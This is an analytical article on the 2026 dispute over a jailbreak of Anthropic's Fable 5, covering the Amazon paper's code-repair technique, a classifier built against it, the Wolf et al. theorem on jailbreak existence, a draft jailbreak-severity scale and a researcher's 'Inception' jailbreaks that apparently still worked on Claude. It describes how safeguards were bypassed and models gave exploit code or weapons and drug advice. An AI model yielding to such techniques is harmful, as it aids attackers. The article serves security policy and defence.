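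Anthropic's description of the same result sounds more worrying. It says Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two descriptions are compatible because a script that tests a repair has to try to trigger the flaw, so running it on the unrepaired software can demonstrate an attack. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and does not think it counts as a bypass.

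Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models. Anthropic had already said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

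This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon paper gave attackers very little. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the researchers tried it on flaws that were already known or that they had planted. A request to fix some code might also lead Fable 5 to a flaw that no weaker model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but it published no results on harder code. A direct test would be to collect flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and count how many of them Fable 5 finds with the technique.

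Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper, so their letter is a judgment about the model's value to defenders more than about the jailbreak.

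The best argument for the government's side is that Anthropic itself had judged the unguarded model too dangerous to release, as *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, points out. If people could easily get around the safeguards, the public version would be dangerous too. That reasoning is sound, but it depends on the jailbreak giving access to the dangerous abilities, and no public evidence shows that this one did.

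### A classifier for one technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in the Amazon paper, and reports that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. This second claim matters because an attacker can repeat a blocked request.

The 99% figure also applies to only one technique, and an attacker can look for another. Moussouris had argued before the repair that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, because defenders need a model to fix code and test the fix. Anthropic's results partly support her, because the new classifier that blocked the technique also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic narrowed its cybersecurity safeguards again for Fable 5.1.

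When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration as Fable 5, so the repair may hardly change what the user gets for the exact tasks in the Amazon paper. It could make a real difference on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Tom's Hardware reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when it ordered the suspension. Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's view. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations,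 though it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

### The demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Other reports describe a narrower demand. *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, by 张, reports that officials told Anthropic on June 18 to fix the problem they had identified and stop arguing that the government had exaggerated it. The NSA had concluded that users could bypass the safeguards that block the underlying model's sensitive abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. CAISI and the NSA said they did not have enough staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model, so they wanted Anthropic to keep testing all its leading models and report what it found.

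A company can meet the second demand, but the first would probably keep every useful model off the market. If each researcher who examines a model has a 1% chance of finding a minor bypass in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten researchers and above 99% with 500. Under a rule that withdraws a model after any jailbreak, the models most likely to be withdrawn would therefore be popular ones and those whose developers invite the most testing, which would give developers a good reason to stop inviting testers.

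The government did not hold Anthropic to the strict version of its demand. It lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique, on the same day that the company repeated that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. These commitments are much closer to the narrower demand.

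### A theorem about jailbreaks

People who say that no model can resist every jailbreak sometimes cite a mathematical proof by Wolf, Wies and colleagues in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behavior rarer without eliminating it, there is always some prompt that brings the behavior back.

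They treat the model's output *P* as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved (*P*₋) and one well behaved (*P*₊):

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. Safety training can make α very small. The model then predicts what comes next based on the text so far, and text that would be typical of the bad component makes that component more likely to be the one that is "speaking." By Bayes' rule, after a prompt *s*,

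odds of the bad component = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) ÷ *P*₊(*s*)]

The proof assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before. It also assumes that the two components always remain different enough to tell apart, so that each further sentence typical of the bad one raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. The prompt can then push the good component's weight down to any small value ε, and the number of sentences it needs is roughly

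*n* ≈ [ln(1 ÷ α) + ln(1 ÷ ε)] ÷ β

For example, if β is 0.5 and α is one in a thousand, a prompt of about 23 sentences brings the bad component's weight to 99%. If better training reduces α a thousandfold, to one in a million, the prompt needs about 37 sentences, only 14 more, because the required length depends on the logarithm of α.

The theorem is about whether a jailbreak prompt exists, not how hard it is to find. The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad component would produce, and an attacker can't separate that component from the rest of a closed model. Random search would be hopeless because there are far too many possible 23-sentence texts. Attackers have better methods, but the theorem puts no limit on how much effort those methods take.

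The theorem also covers only a model by itself. Fable 5 sits behind classifiers, which are supposed to detect inputs such as a long prompt full of text typical of a badly behaved model. The attacker needs a prompt that gets past the classifiers and changes the model's behavior. Such a prompt may well exist, since classifiers make mistakes too, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also does not account for a company that limits the length of prompts or closes an account after a hundred failed attempts.

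The theorem's assumptions may not fit real models well either. A real model might not divide neatly into a good and a bad component, and the theorem would not apply if training removed a behavior completely (α = 0). The theorem also covers behavior, not ability, so a prompt that makes a model willing to help with an attack does not make its help correct.

The AI Security Leaderboard is a good reason not to read too much into the theorem. If the theorem applies to language models in general, it applies to both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Yet FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 cheaply and could not jailbreak Fable 5 with the same methods. The theorem can't explain that difference, which matters most for misuse.

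The UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested by late 2025, which is better evidence that full resistance to jailbreaks is not yet achievable.

The misuse risk from the kind of request in the Amazon paper is clear without a theorem, because an attacker who asks a model to fix some code can send exactly the same message as the programmer who maintains it. The practical aim is to make serious jailbreaks rare, difficult and short-lived, which requires developers and governments to agree on which jailbreaks are serious.

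### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

In June, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and officials called it dangerous, but the two sides had no previously agreed standard for judging its severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

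The score comes from four questions about a jailbreak:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? The score is high if it speeds up even experts, and lower if an expert has to sort the good answers from the bad.
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort does someone who knows the technique need to turn it into a working attack?
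- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, because nobody can fix the weakness soon or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another one.

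Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak, so a company with a hundred minor jailbreaks could be safer than a company with one critical jailbreak. News reports tend to count jailbreaks, which would make the first company look less safe.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

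### Scoring the June finding

The draft's rules can be applied to the Amazon paper. The scores below are a worked example and not an official rating.

| Question | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Zero, which ends the scoring at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws in different code | Would be above zero |
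| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but people had to do several further steps by hand | Would be low or medium |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but news outlets described it within days | Would start low and rise to the maximum |

On this evidence, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension gets the lowest possible level. The factors in the last three rows don't affect this result, but they would have mattered if the capability gain had been higher. In that case, the publicity around the suspension would have made the jailbreak more dangerous, because any attacker could have learned from it how the jailbreak worked.

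An official could object that the first row rates what the researchers got from the model, while the government may have worried about what a more ambitious user could get with the same technique. If Fable 5 could find flaws with it that no other public model could find, the capability gain would be well above zero, and the technique's breadth and simplicity would raise the level further. The scale doesn't settle the dispute, but it narrows it to whether Fable 5 can find such flaws, which an experiment on harder code could test.

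Officials had known about the paper for roughly a day when they set the 90-minute deadline, while Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing it with the government, Amazon and others. A severity scale would have helped in June only if somebody could have produced a rough score within hours.

### Who gives the score?

The draft's obvious weakness is that the developer would often rate jailbreaks of its own model. Anthropic had strong reasons to want a low score in June, when its best product was offline and it had already filed to sell shares. How it defines a jailbreak matters too. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had obtained sensitive information from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and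 give meaningful help. That definition may be sensible, but it lets a company say that nobody has jailbroken its model even when people are getting answers the company meant to block.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed its own way to rate jailbreaks. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the security industry's system for scoring software flaws. The proposal's criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which roughly match the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to invent a convenient standard. But the Forum is still a group of developers, so someone outside it would need to check the scores, with access to the jailbreak, the model and the weaker models for comparison.

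Scores can also go out of date. The capability gain usually falls as other models catch up, so an old score exaggerates the danger. But the same technique might work on the developer's next, more capable model, and then a score of zero would be falsely reassuring. A developer would have to retest old jailbreaks, including the harmless ones, on every new model.

A complaint published in December suggests that this does not always happen. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to the original account in IEEE Spectrum, a researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University described seven jailbreaks in July. The jailbreaks got models to explain how to make petrol bombs and methamphetamine and to give advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved."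 A few days before the company went public in November, he retried one of them, a technique called Inception, and the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports.

This account comes from one researcher, who retested only one of the two techniques. His examples are also unrelated to the cybersecurity safeguards in the June dispute, and information about petrol bombs would score very low on capability gain. Still, "resolved" should mean that the reported prompts no longer work.

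The technique may also be much older than July. In an advisory that The Hacker News (2025) covered in April 2025, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates reports of security flaws, listed Claude among several AI services affected by a jailbreak with the same name. If it is the same technique, it had been public for about 19 months when he tried it again, and would get the highest score for discoverability.

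### Reporting a jailbreak

The process for reporting the finding also failed in the June case. Amazon told Anthropic first, as security researchers usually do. But the finding then reached the government through a chief executive's chance remark, several other companies made their own calls, and Anthropic learned of the government's concern shortly before it had to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

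Anthropic has since promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and to notify the government about them. It opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock. It says it will start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid.

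These promises cover the jailbreaks that Anthropic considers serious. The researcher who complained in December had reported something that probably doesn't qualify, and a company with thousands of reports has to handle such cases last. It could at least tell the researcher that it has decided not to fix the problem, which would be more honest than calling it resolved.

### Government review before release

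Government review had begun before the suspension. On June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before general release. The order divided the testing among several security agencies, including the NSA, rather than giving CAISI the central role.

Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the release date several times and that they did not object. This early access did not prevent the conflict. Testers with a few weeks can miss a jailbreak that thousands of users will find, and if they do find it, they still have to decide whether it is serious enough to delay the release.

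After the suspension, Anthropic offered designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for the tests. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent process and the same rules for every developer, both of which, in its view, the June order lacked.

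On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to stagger the release. AISN #76 links the request to cybersecurity concerns like those about Fable 5. The most capable of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better than its predecessors at long tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI said it also had the company's "most robust safety stack to date."

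OpenAI complied but called the limited release a short-term step and said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. The delay was short, since FAR.AI could test Sol through OpenAI's ordinary service in July.

A staggered release avoids the worst part of what happened to Fable 5. If testers find a serious jailbreak while only a few partners have the model, the company can fix it without cutting off millions of people who rely on it. But defenders outside the group have to wait, and without written criteria, officials can favor some companies over others. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, so the government could make sure its own defenses were ready. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime."

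Such a regime would mostly bind American companies. Moussouris predicted in June that foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't restrict, would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November largely proved her right about cybersecurity.
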